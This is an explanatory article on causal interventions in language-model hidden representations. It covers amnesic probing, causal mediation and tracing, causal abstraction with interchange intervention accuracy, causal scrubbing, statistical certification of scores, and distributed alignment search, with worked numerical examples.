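# Causal interventions on hidden representations: from causal abstraction to representation fine-tuning

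## Hidden representations and why researchers intervene on them

A neural network turns an input into an output through intermediate vectors called hidden representations. In a causal intervention, a researcher overwrites all or part of one of these vectors while the network runs, then compares the output with what the network would otherwise have produced. Researchers use this method mainly to find out what the internal parts of language models do. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how computations inside a network produce its behaviour. One branch, causal abstraction, uses interventions to test whether a network carries out a stated algorithm. Interventions also have practical uses. Representation fine-tuning adapts a model by editing its hidden representations, and developers can add a steering vector to those representations to shift the model's behaviour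 in a chosen direction.

### How a transformer builds its representations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 of them. Within each layer, attention heads first move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons, then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of layer ℓ as follows, where h(ℓ−1) stands for the vectors that enter the layer:

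h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so the vector at one position after layer 20 equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of twenty attention blocks and twenty MLPs at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

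Information that one layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. Overwriting the stream at layer 15 therefore changes the input of every later layer at that position. The change also reaches later positions through attention. In GPT-type models, it never reaches earlier positions, because a token cannot draw on later tokens.

The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful, and a property such as grammatical number may lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates. A set of such directions spans a subspace. Attention heads often work in subspaces of only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

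### Weights, freezing and fine-tuning

A model's hidden representations change with every input, while its weights, the numbers in its matrices, stay the same. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, a procedure of many small steps that each reduce a measure of error on example data. Freezing weights means leaving them unchanged during training. Researchers often freeze a whole model and train a small addition to it, so that what they learn is about the original model.

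Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular task. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes most or all of the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. The standard method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the shared inner dimension of B and A), B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

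### Why reading a representation is not enough

The older way to study hidden representations is probing. A researcher runs sentences through a frozen model, records the vector for each word, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the word, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, from the vector alone. If the probe does well on words outside its training data, the vectors contain information about that property. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what a network's vectors contain.

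A model's hidden representations can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier results that cast doubt on the catalogue of properties that probes had found. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict linguistically meaningless noise labels, and under certain conditions the probes still beat chance. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them.

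*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal to explain why decoding a concept from a layer does not show that the layer computes it. Suppose a probe can tell, from the vectors at one layer, whether a model will refuse a request. Some other concept in an earlier layer may influence both the vectors and the refusal, in which case altering the vectors would not change whether the model refuses.

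### Causal models and interventions

To separate the two cases, one has to intervene, and the standard account of interventions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this account for neural networks. In that version, a causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with either a constant (a hard intervention) or a different function (a soft intervention), and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

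A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't make it rain. The needle's position is now set by the hand instead of the air pressure, and the weather never depended on the needle. Using a probe is like reading the barometer, in that it can show that a hidden representation predicts some property, but not that the model's output depends on that representation.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal experiments. Their variables are the numbers they compute, their mechanisms are known formulas, and an experimenter can set any of the numbers exactly. As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, an experimenter can run the same sentence through a network twice, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The hard part is deciding what to overwrite, what to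 replace it with, and what the result shows. Joshi and colleagues argue that an intervention that changes a model's refusal behavior supports a claim about its effect under the conditions tested, but not a claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism.

### Deleting a property: amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses a property, deleting that property should hurt the model's performance. They worked with BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. In their main experiment, they edited its final representation of each word by removing the directions from which a linear probe could read the property.

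Their deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the property, zeroes out the directions the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until the latest probe scores within a point of always guessing the most common class. BERT's own output layer then predicts the word from the reduced vector. As a control, the experimenters deleted the same number of random directions.

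When the input contains the word to be predicted, BERT identifies it correctly 94.12 per cent of the time. Removing the directions that encode coarse part of speech (twelve classes such as noun, verb and determiner) lowered accuracy to 61.92 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65 per cent. In a harder task, where BERT had to guess a masked word, removing part-of-speech information mostly hurt predictions of function words. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners, but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns.

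The results for phrase boundaries were quite different. A probe could recognise the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing the more common answer, yet deleting that information raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent. The representation contained the information, but the output layer did not use it. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and in the masked version, deleting the information from the middle layers did some harm.

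Later work found a smaller part-of-speech effect. INLP deletes 264 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors to remove coarse part of speech, and 738 to remove syntactic dependency labels. Deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12 per cent. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name that deletes fewer directions, argued that after the loss of hundreds of directions the damage can hardly be attributed to the missing concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, then repeated the experiment with LEACE, which needs only twelve directions for coarse part of speech. Accuracy fell from 94.12 to 90.18 per cent, compared with 93.95 per cent after random deletion. BERT's output layer does use part of speech, but coarse categories account for about four points of accuracy,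 where the original figure suggested thirty-two. Removing finer categories had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 70.96 per cent.

### Following an effect through the network: causal mediation

Amnesic probing tests whether a given property matters. Vig and colleagues instead started from a behaviour, gender bias in GPT-2, and looked for the components that carry it. They used causal mediation analysis, which Pearl illustrated with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the illness. Mediation analysis splits the drug's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the aspirin, the mediator. In a network, the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

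For the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues ran the nurse sentence, overwrote that neuron with its value from the man sentence, and recorded how much the ratio changed. To measure the direct effect, they ran the man sentence and held the neuron at its value from the nurse sentence.

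They treated attention heads in the same way, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", in which they changed the pronoun. In the smallest standard GPT-2, overwriting ten heads had as large an effect as overwriting all 144, and the first six that the selection procedure picked came from layers 4 and 5. The procedure selected heads by the size of their contribution, and many of the remaining heads reduce the effect, so some of the other 134 may cancel one another out. For neurons, the strongest effects were instead in the embeddings and the first layer.

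### Restoring a fact: causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used mediation to investigate where a language model stores facts. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the experimenters record every hidden representation.
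2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one hidden representation with its value from the clean run, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Vectors near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, since the model is about to answer there, but the effect at the earlier site was a new finding. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLPs' contribution at that site, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the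 middle layers use a vector that identifies the subject to look up facts about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

The early site also appears in other models, but the relative roles of MLPs and attention are less settled. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language model it tested, with both MLPs and attention active at each. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models and found the early-MLP pattern in the GPT and LLaMA families, whereas early attention layers mattered more in models based on Qwen. The Qwen result depended on the method. A second test, which put the corrupted attention outputs back, barely reduced the effect, and only a more drastic test, which zeroed the outputs of five layers at a time, supported the role of attention.

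Meng and colleagues used their causal tracing results to choose where to edit the model with ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact in the weights of one MLP. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing result for a fact predicts how well an edit to that fact works, using 652 facts in the model GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to only 94.8 per cent. Edits succeeded at almost any layer, including layers where tracing had found little. Causal tracing shows which vectors can repair a damaged answer, but it is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

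### What location leaves out

Suppose the trace is right, and restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of "Space Needle" brings back "Seattle". The vector might encode the city itself. It might instead encode only the building's identity, from which later layers work out the city, or several facts, from which later layers select one. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it restores everything in the vector at once.

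Geiger and colleagues state the limitation precisely by expressing the methods as causal models. Mediation analysis compares the network with a three-variable model of input, mediator and output. Deletion experiments need only an input, an output and a binary variable between them for whether the component is intact or removed. Neither model includes steps such as "compare the first two items" or "carry the one", so neither method can test whether the network follows a particular algorithm. Testing that requires a causal model that includes the algorithm's intermediate steps. It also requires interchange interventions, in which researchers copy values from the network's run on one input into its run on another and check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

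## Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and always gets the right answer. It might add a and b first and then add c, add b and c first and then add a, or sum all three in one step. The answer is the same in every case, so ordinary testing cannot show which procedure the network uses. An interchange intervention can, because the procedures respond differently when an experimenter changes an intermediate result.

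*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with the example of a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesised algorithm adds a and b to get an intermediate variable S, then adds c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. If an experimenter runs the algorithm on the base input but sets S to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. The experimenter then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the vector at the location thought to hold S with the vector from the same location in the network's run on (4, 5, 6). If the network outputs 12, it passes this trial.

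The algorithm is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm has a corresponding intervention on the network with a matching effect.

A toy network from the same paper shows how a trial can fail. It has three hidden neurons: a sum neuron holding a + b, a total neuron holding a + b + c, and a copy neuron holding c. The output uses only the total neuron. The network never makes a mistake, and a probe would find a + b in the sum neuron with perfect accuracy. Yet replacing the sum neuron's 3 with the source's 9 leaves the output at 6, where the algorithm predicts 12. If the output instead adds the sum and copy neurons, the network gives the same answers on every input, but the swap now changes the output to 12.

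### The test, step by step

1. **Write the high-level model.** The experimenter lists the variables and a mechanism for each. Here a, b and c are inputs, S = a + b, and the output is S + c.
2. **Propose an alignment map.** The map pairs the algorithm's inputs and outputs with the network's, and pairs S with a location inside the network, such as one neuron or the vector at one layer and token position. Experimenters often try many locations and repeat the remaining steps for each.
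3. **Sample pairs of inputs.** Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs of base and source, few enough to try them all. Tasks involving language require a sample.
4. **Swap in both systems.** For each pair, the experimenter sets S in the algorithm to its source value, and overwrites the aligned location in the network with its source vector.
5. **Compare the outputs.** The trial succeeds if the network's output matches the algorithm's.
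6. **Compute the score.** Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials that succeed.

The toy network whose output adds the sum and copy neurons has an IIA of 100 per cent. The one whose output ignores the sum neuron has an IIA of 6.7 per cent over all million pairs. The second figure is above zero because the base and source inputs sometimes have the same a + b. The algorithm then predicts no change in the output, so a neuron with no effect passes the test. Such passes are far more common on tasks with only two or three possible answers, where they may account for much of a fairly high IIA.

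If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Pairs of different inputs also test combinations that the network has never processed, such as an S of 9 inside a run on (1, 2, 3).

### The formal condition

Geiger and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, express the relation as a single equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

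τ(Solve(L, i)) = Solve(H, ω(i))

- L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model (the algorithm).
- i is an intervention on the network. In the example, it feeds in (1, 2, 3) and sets the location for S to the vector from (4, 5, 6).
- Solve(L, i) is the value of every variable in the network, hidden ones included, once it has run under that intervention.
- τ (tau) translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm.
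- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Here ω(i) feeds in (1, 2, 3) and sets S to 9.

The left side intervenes on the network and then translates the result into the algorithm's terms. The right side translates the intervention first and then carries it out in the algorithm. Both must give a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, S = 9 and an output of 12, and they must agree for every intervention that ω covers.

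Experimenters define τ for hidden vectors by running each input through both systems and assigning the network's vector the value that the algorithm computes for S. For example, the vector from (4, 5, 6) maps to 9. If (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 3) produced the same vector, τ would have to map it to both 3 and 9, so the abstraction would fail for that alignment. τ is undefined for vectors that no input produces, so the test uses values copied from real runs instead of arbitrary numbers.

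Any alignment of this kind simplifies the network by leaving out some of its variables, merging others into groups, and mapping many values of a group to one value of the algorithm's variable. In the toy network that passes the test, the alignment leaves out the total neuron.

Geiger and colleagues also built a network that satisfies the equation exactly. It takes four shapes and returns true if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair, and the researchers chose the weights by hand so that four hidden neurons carry each variable. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations for swaps from one source and 531,441 for swaps of both variables from separate sources. Their code confirmed that the equation holds for every combination. In a network that learned the same task from examples,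 the two variables are not necessarily in separate neurons, so the researchers had to look for them in a rotated coordinate system.

### Where the definition comes from

The equation comes from general work on causality. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models with different variables can both accurately describe the same system, as models of a computer's circuits and of its program can. They called this relation an exact transformation and defined it for hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), Beckers and Halpern added a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own non-overlapping cluster of low-level variables, and gave examples that satisfy only the 2017 definition. The 2021 work on neural networks adopted constructive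 abstraction, with sets of neurons as the clusters.

Non-overlapping clusters are a poor fit for networks in which one neuron contributes to several concepts, because a hard intervention on that neuron overwrites its part in all of them. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the equation to operations that build a variable's new mechanism out of its old one. In one of their examples, setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397, so the result depends on the other digits. These operations behave like ordinary interventions as long as changes to different digits give the same result in either order and a later change to a digit overrides an earlier one. Changes along perpendicular directions in a vector space follow the same rules, so the extended definition covers variables spread over many neurons.

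The extension brings many methods under one definition. Besides causal mediation, causal tracing and concept erasure, these include path patching (which follows an effect along a chosen route through the network), circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders (which break a representation into many features, few of them active at once) and activation steering. The methods differ in how much of an algorithm they test. LIME, which explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour near a given input, compares only inputs and outputs. It would explain the two toy adders in the same way because they give the same answers.

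Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which requires choosing a measure of how far the two sides of the equation differ, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic to summarise the differences. IIA checks whether the outputs match and averages the results. An earlier definition by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern uses the largest difference instead, so one badly wrong trial in a million would determine the score, but would barely change IIA. The average is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether an explanation is broadly right, but one who needs it never to fail would want the maximum.

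### An experiment on natural language inference

The 2021 paper applied the test to natural language inference, a much harder task than addition. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The dataset, MQNLI, consists of generated sentences with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm labels each pair by comparing corresponding phrases in the two sentences and combining the results step by step up a tree.

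Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on it. A version of BERT reached 88.5 per cent on the hardest test set. A bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, reached only 46.3 per cent, although it had learned its training examples almost perfectly. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned to compute something like the tree.

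They tested 13 simplified versions of the labelling algorithm, each with one intermediate variable, the relation between one pair of corresponding words or phrases. For each variable they tried dozens of locations in BERT, mostly the vectors above the relevant words at each of its 12 layers. At each location they ran all one million ordered pairings of 1,000 sampled sentence pairs, counting only sentence pairs that the network had labelled correctly.

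The 2021 score is stricter than IIA, which came a year later. The researchers linked two examples if the swap gave the predicted label in both directions, then looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. The abstraction holds without exception within such a set. At least one swap in the set also had to change the algorithm's answer, so that a location with no influence could not pass.

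BERT matched the algorithm best on the relation between the two object noun phrases. At layer 4, above the adjective position of the first sentence's object, it did so on a set of 383 of the 1,000 examples. For the other 12 variables, its largest sets held between 5.5 and 21.4 per cent of the sample. The LSTM reached 0.7 per cent for the object noun phrases and never exceeded 2.5 per cent for any variable. Probes could read the noun-phrase relation from nearly every location in BERT that the researchers examined, but the swaps worked at only a few.

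This is good evidence that BERT had acquired some of the tree's structure and the LSTM almost none, but weaker evidence about which parts BERT had acquired. More than 600 examples lay outside the best set, and one swap that changes the answer is a weak requirement for a set of 383. The researchers also tried 22 neighbouring hypotheses, which left out one or two of the four words in the noun-phrase comparison or added a word from elsewhere. None scored higher than the best hypothesis's 38.3 per cent, but adding the first sentence's subject noun gave 37.2 per cent and adding its verb gave 35.6. These scores are so close that the experiment can hardly establish exactly which words the layer 4 vector compares.

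### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. It also tests a hypothesised algorithm by replacing hidden representations, but it uses replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

In the addition example, the hypothesis implies that only the value of a + b matters at the location for S. On the input (1, 2, 3), scrubbing overwrites that location with a vector from a random input in which a + b is also 3, such as (3, 0, 7). It overwrites the location for c with a vector from another input in which c is 3, such as (8, 8, 3). Every part of the network that the hypothesis leaves out receives values from unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the network still outputs 6. The score is the share of the network's original performance that remains, measured over many inputs.

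The two tests check different parts of a hypothesis. Scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable at each step, and never checks that an S of 9 leads to 12. It does check that the rest of the network is irrelevant. An interchange intervention on S leaves the rest of the network as the base input set it, so it doesn't show where the network keeps c. The toy network whose output depends only on the total neuron fails both tests, for different reasons. It fails the interchange test because the output stays at 6 when it should become 12. Under scrubbing, replacing the sum neuron's value with an equal one does no harm, but the network still fails because scrubbing also scrambles the total neuron, which the hypothesis left out.

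Geiger and colleagues group causal scrubbing with methods that remove or disable components. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, places it on the boundary between measuring how faithful a simplified explanation is and measuring how much selected components contribute to a behaviour, because it can do either depending on the score researchers report.

### What an average IIA hides

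An IIA of 78 per cent could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong on all inputs, or exactly right on most of them and useless on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to tell which. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, as in the 2021 experiment. They then search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked, because requiring every pair to be linked would let a few failures break up a large group. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier works, the division is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample.

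They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to evaluate the formula "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are each true half the time. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one location in layer 7, the IIA was about 78 per cent. The inputs there fell into two groups, according to whether "p and q" was true. When "p and q" is false, the answer is r. The location held r, which looked like the final answer because the two so often coincide. A location that carries only r should score 81 per cent on this test, so the 78 per cent seemed promising but did not show that the location held the final answer.

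Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the hypothesis as a variable and repeated the procedure, which next separated out p. The result also showed that the network computes "(p and q) or r" rather than "(p or r) and (q or r)". Testing the network's answers could not have distinguished the two formulas, because they are logically equivalent.

The method also works on a model that the researchers did not train. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled the cup. An earlier study had proposed that the model finds the answer through the position of the relevant statement in the list. The linked pairs made up only 24 per cent of the total, but they showed that the hypothesis held for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for the six in between. The earlier study had found the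 same pattern by inspecting each position by hand. IIA was 90 per cent on the inputs selected by a classifier that used only the statement's position, and 98 per cent on those selected by a classifier that used features of the model's hidden representations.

A third case shows that a high IIA within a group means little unless some swaps in the group should change the answer. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that carries the language spoken in a city, and found one with an IIA of only 14.3 per cent on new examples. Grouping the cities produced an English-speaking cluster and a Spanish-speaking cluster, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. But a swap between two English-speaking cities replaces English with English, so the algorithm predicts no change, and even a subspace with no influence on the answer would pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates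 a few major languages without representing language in general.

The procedure must start from a task and a candidate algorithm, and the experiments mostly involve one variable at a time. Li and colleagues expect errors to accumulate and large, clean groups to become harder to find when several variables interact.

### How certain the score is

Even where an average is the right summary, the reported IIA is an estimate from a limited number of swaps. In Asiaee's approach, the researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The true score is the average over all of them, and the experiment estimates it from a sample.

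With n swaps, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the estimate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. But this assumes that the researcher chose n in advance. Someone who checks the score after every hundred swaps and stops when it looks good is more likely to report a score that is high by chance.

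Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95 per cent probability, however often the researcher looks. The simplest version divides the 5 per cent risk of error among all possible stopping points, which more than doubles the margin at 1,000 swaps, to about 9.5 points. In a more efficient version, for each possible true score, an imaginary gambler makes a series of bets that the score is wrong. If the score is right, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5 per cent, so the researcher can rule out any score for which it does. These intervals narrow quickly when the results vary little, as when nearly every swap succeeds.

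A researcher can also use the method to look for failures by sampling more of the swaps that seem likely to fail. This would normally lower the estimate, so Asiaee gives those swaps less weight, which keeps the estimate tied to the interventions originally declared. This approach is more useful for finding counterexamples than for confirming a high score, where it doubled the number of swaps needed in one test.

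Asiaee tested the intervals on simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept the 256 hidden neurons, out of 512, whose values varied most. When each of those neurons had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the simplified and original networks agreed 99.0 per cent of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,141 for the simpler intervals. When the chance of a swap was 50 per cent, agreement fell to 68.9 per cent, and none of the simplified versions could be certified at 90 per cent.

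The same simplified network scored 99.0 per cent in one test and 68.9 per cent in the other, so an IIA has a definite meaning only when the interventions are specified. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both mild and severe interventions. A researcher who tries dozens of locations and reports the best, as in the 2021 experiment, will also tend to overstate that location's score unless the intervals account for the number of attempts.

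Asiaee also applied the intervals to groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The model had to end a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, for example, the right name is Mary. Restoring 3 heads recovered 96.4 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2 per cent. After 2,000 trials, the simple margin was about 7 points and the betting margin about half a point. The experiment measures how much the heads contribute, but does not test whether they implement a particular algorithm.

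Asiaee states that certification establishes how often swaps succeed under the declared conditions, not whether the hypothesis captures the network's causal structure. Even a misleading alignment map can have a certified IIA of 99 per cent, especially if the map is flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm.

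## Learning which directions carry a variable

The tests described so far require guessing where in the network a variable lies. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, so it is easy to miss the best group. There may also be no right group, if a network's concepts are overlapping patterns across many neurons, as Smolensky, Rumelhart, McClelland and others argued in the 1980s. A network that implements the algorithm could then fail every test that swaps whole neurons.

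Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Instead of relying on a guess about which directions in a hidden representation carry each variable, DAS learns them by gradient descent while keeping the network frozen.

### A network that computes AND

The paper explains the idea with a network of two hidden neurons that computes logical AND. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the network calculates:

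h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

A positive output means true. The input (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the other three inputs give negative numbers, so the network computes AND correctly on every input. The hypothesised algorithm copies the inputs into two variables, V1 and V2, and returns V1 AND V2.

The obvious alignment, which matches h1 to V1 and h2 to V2, is not an exact abstraction because it fails on at least one pair of inputs. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), giving V1 its source value in the algorithm produces 1 AND 1, which is true. In the network, h1 is 0.60 on the source and h2 is 0.94 on the base, so swapping h1 produces 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is false.

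It is also the only failure among the sixteen possible base-source pairs, so the IIA for h1 is about 94 per cent. The algorithm predicts a changed answer for only four of the sixteen pairs.

0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The network's weights rotate the inputs by that angle, so each hidden neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the vector (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates y1 and y2, which equal x1 and x2. They are (0, 1) on the base and (1, 1) on the source. Swapping in the source's y1 changes the base's coordinates to (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The output is now 0.08, which counts as true, as the algorithm predicts. With V1 aligned to y1 and V2 to y2, every swap succeeds, although the network itself hasn't changed.

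### Swapping part of a vector

Geiger and colleagues call this operation a distributed interchange intervention (DII). *ReFT* (2024), which later adapted it for fine-tuning, gives a compact formula for the case of one source input:

DII(b, s, R) = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

- b is the hidden vector at the chosen layer and position when the network runs on the base input. It has d numbers.
- s is the vector at the same place when the network runs on the source input.
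- R is a matrix with r rows and d columns. Each row is a direction in representation space, and together the rows span the subspace to swap.
- Rb and Rs are the coordinates of the two vectors within that subspace, r numbers each. Their difference is the change that the swap has to make.
- Rᵀ, the transpose of R, converts this change back into a vector of d numbers, ready to add to b.

In the AND network, the subspace for V1 has a single direction, and R is the row (0.94, 0.34). R times the base vector (−0.34, 0.94) is 0, and R times the source vector (0.60, 1.28) is 1. So the change is 1 × (0.94, 0.34), and adding it to the base vector gives (0.60, 1.28), the same result as before.

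The rows of R are orthonormal: each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. RRᵀ is therefore the identity matrix, so the edited vector's coordinates in the subspace are Rb + (Rs − Rb) = Rs, exactly those of the source. If the rows were longer than 1, the edit would overshoot the source's value. The edit leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace as it was in the base. Geiger and colleagues require orthonormal rows so that the search can only rotate a representation, not stretch it.

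Swapping a single neuron is the special case in which R has one row, with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. When R has d rows, the formula replaces the whole vector, which is an ordinary interchange intervention on the layer.

An algorithm with two variables needs two matrices, R1 and R2, with the rows of one perpendicular to the rows of the other. The edited vector is b + R1ᵀ(R1s1 − R1b) + R2ᵀ(R2s2 − R2b). Each variable can take its value from a different source without changing the other, and the part of b outside both subspaces stays the same.

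### The search, step by step

In the AND network the right rotation is known from the weights. In a trained network it has to come from data.

1. **Freeze the network.** The network has already learned its task, and its weights stay fixed from here on. Training them on the examples below would build the algorithm into the network, when the aim is to find out whether it is already there.
2. **Choose a site and a size.** The experimenter picks the layer, the token position and the number of directions for each variable. R starts as a random orthonormal matrix.
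3. **Make counterfactual examples.** Each consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable to swap, and a label. The label is the high-level model's own output after the same swap.
4. **Intervene and measure the error.** The network runs on the base with the DII in place. The error is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network then gives to the label.
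5. **Adjust R.** Gradient descent traces the error back through the frozen upper layers to R and changes R slightly to reduce it. The software represents R in a form that remains orthonormal after every step.
6. **Score the result.** After many rounds of steps 4 and 5, the experimenter computes the IIA of the finished R.

The hypothesis comes in at the third step. Geiger's tutorial *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* gives an example from the earlier hierarchical equality task, which checks whether two pairs both match or both differ. The base is BBCD, whose left pair matches and whose right pair does not, so its answer is false. The source is ABCC, whose answer is also false. If the algorithm runs on BBCD but takes the result of the left comparison from ABCC, neither pair counts as a match and the answer becomes true. The label is therefore true, and an R that copied the source's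 final answer would get it wrong.

Step 4 uses cross-entropy because IIA depends only on how many answers are right. A tiny change to R usually leaves that number the same, so IIA gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Cross-entropy changes with the probability the network gives the label, falling from 0.69 at 50 per cent to 0.01 at 99 per cent.

DAS trains only on labels for the network's output, whereas a probe trains on the value of the left comparison. A direction therefore helps reduce the loss only if changing the representation along it changes the output.

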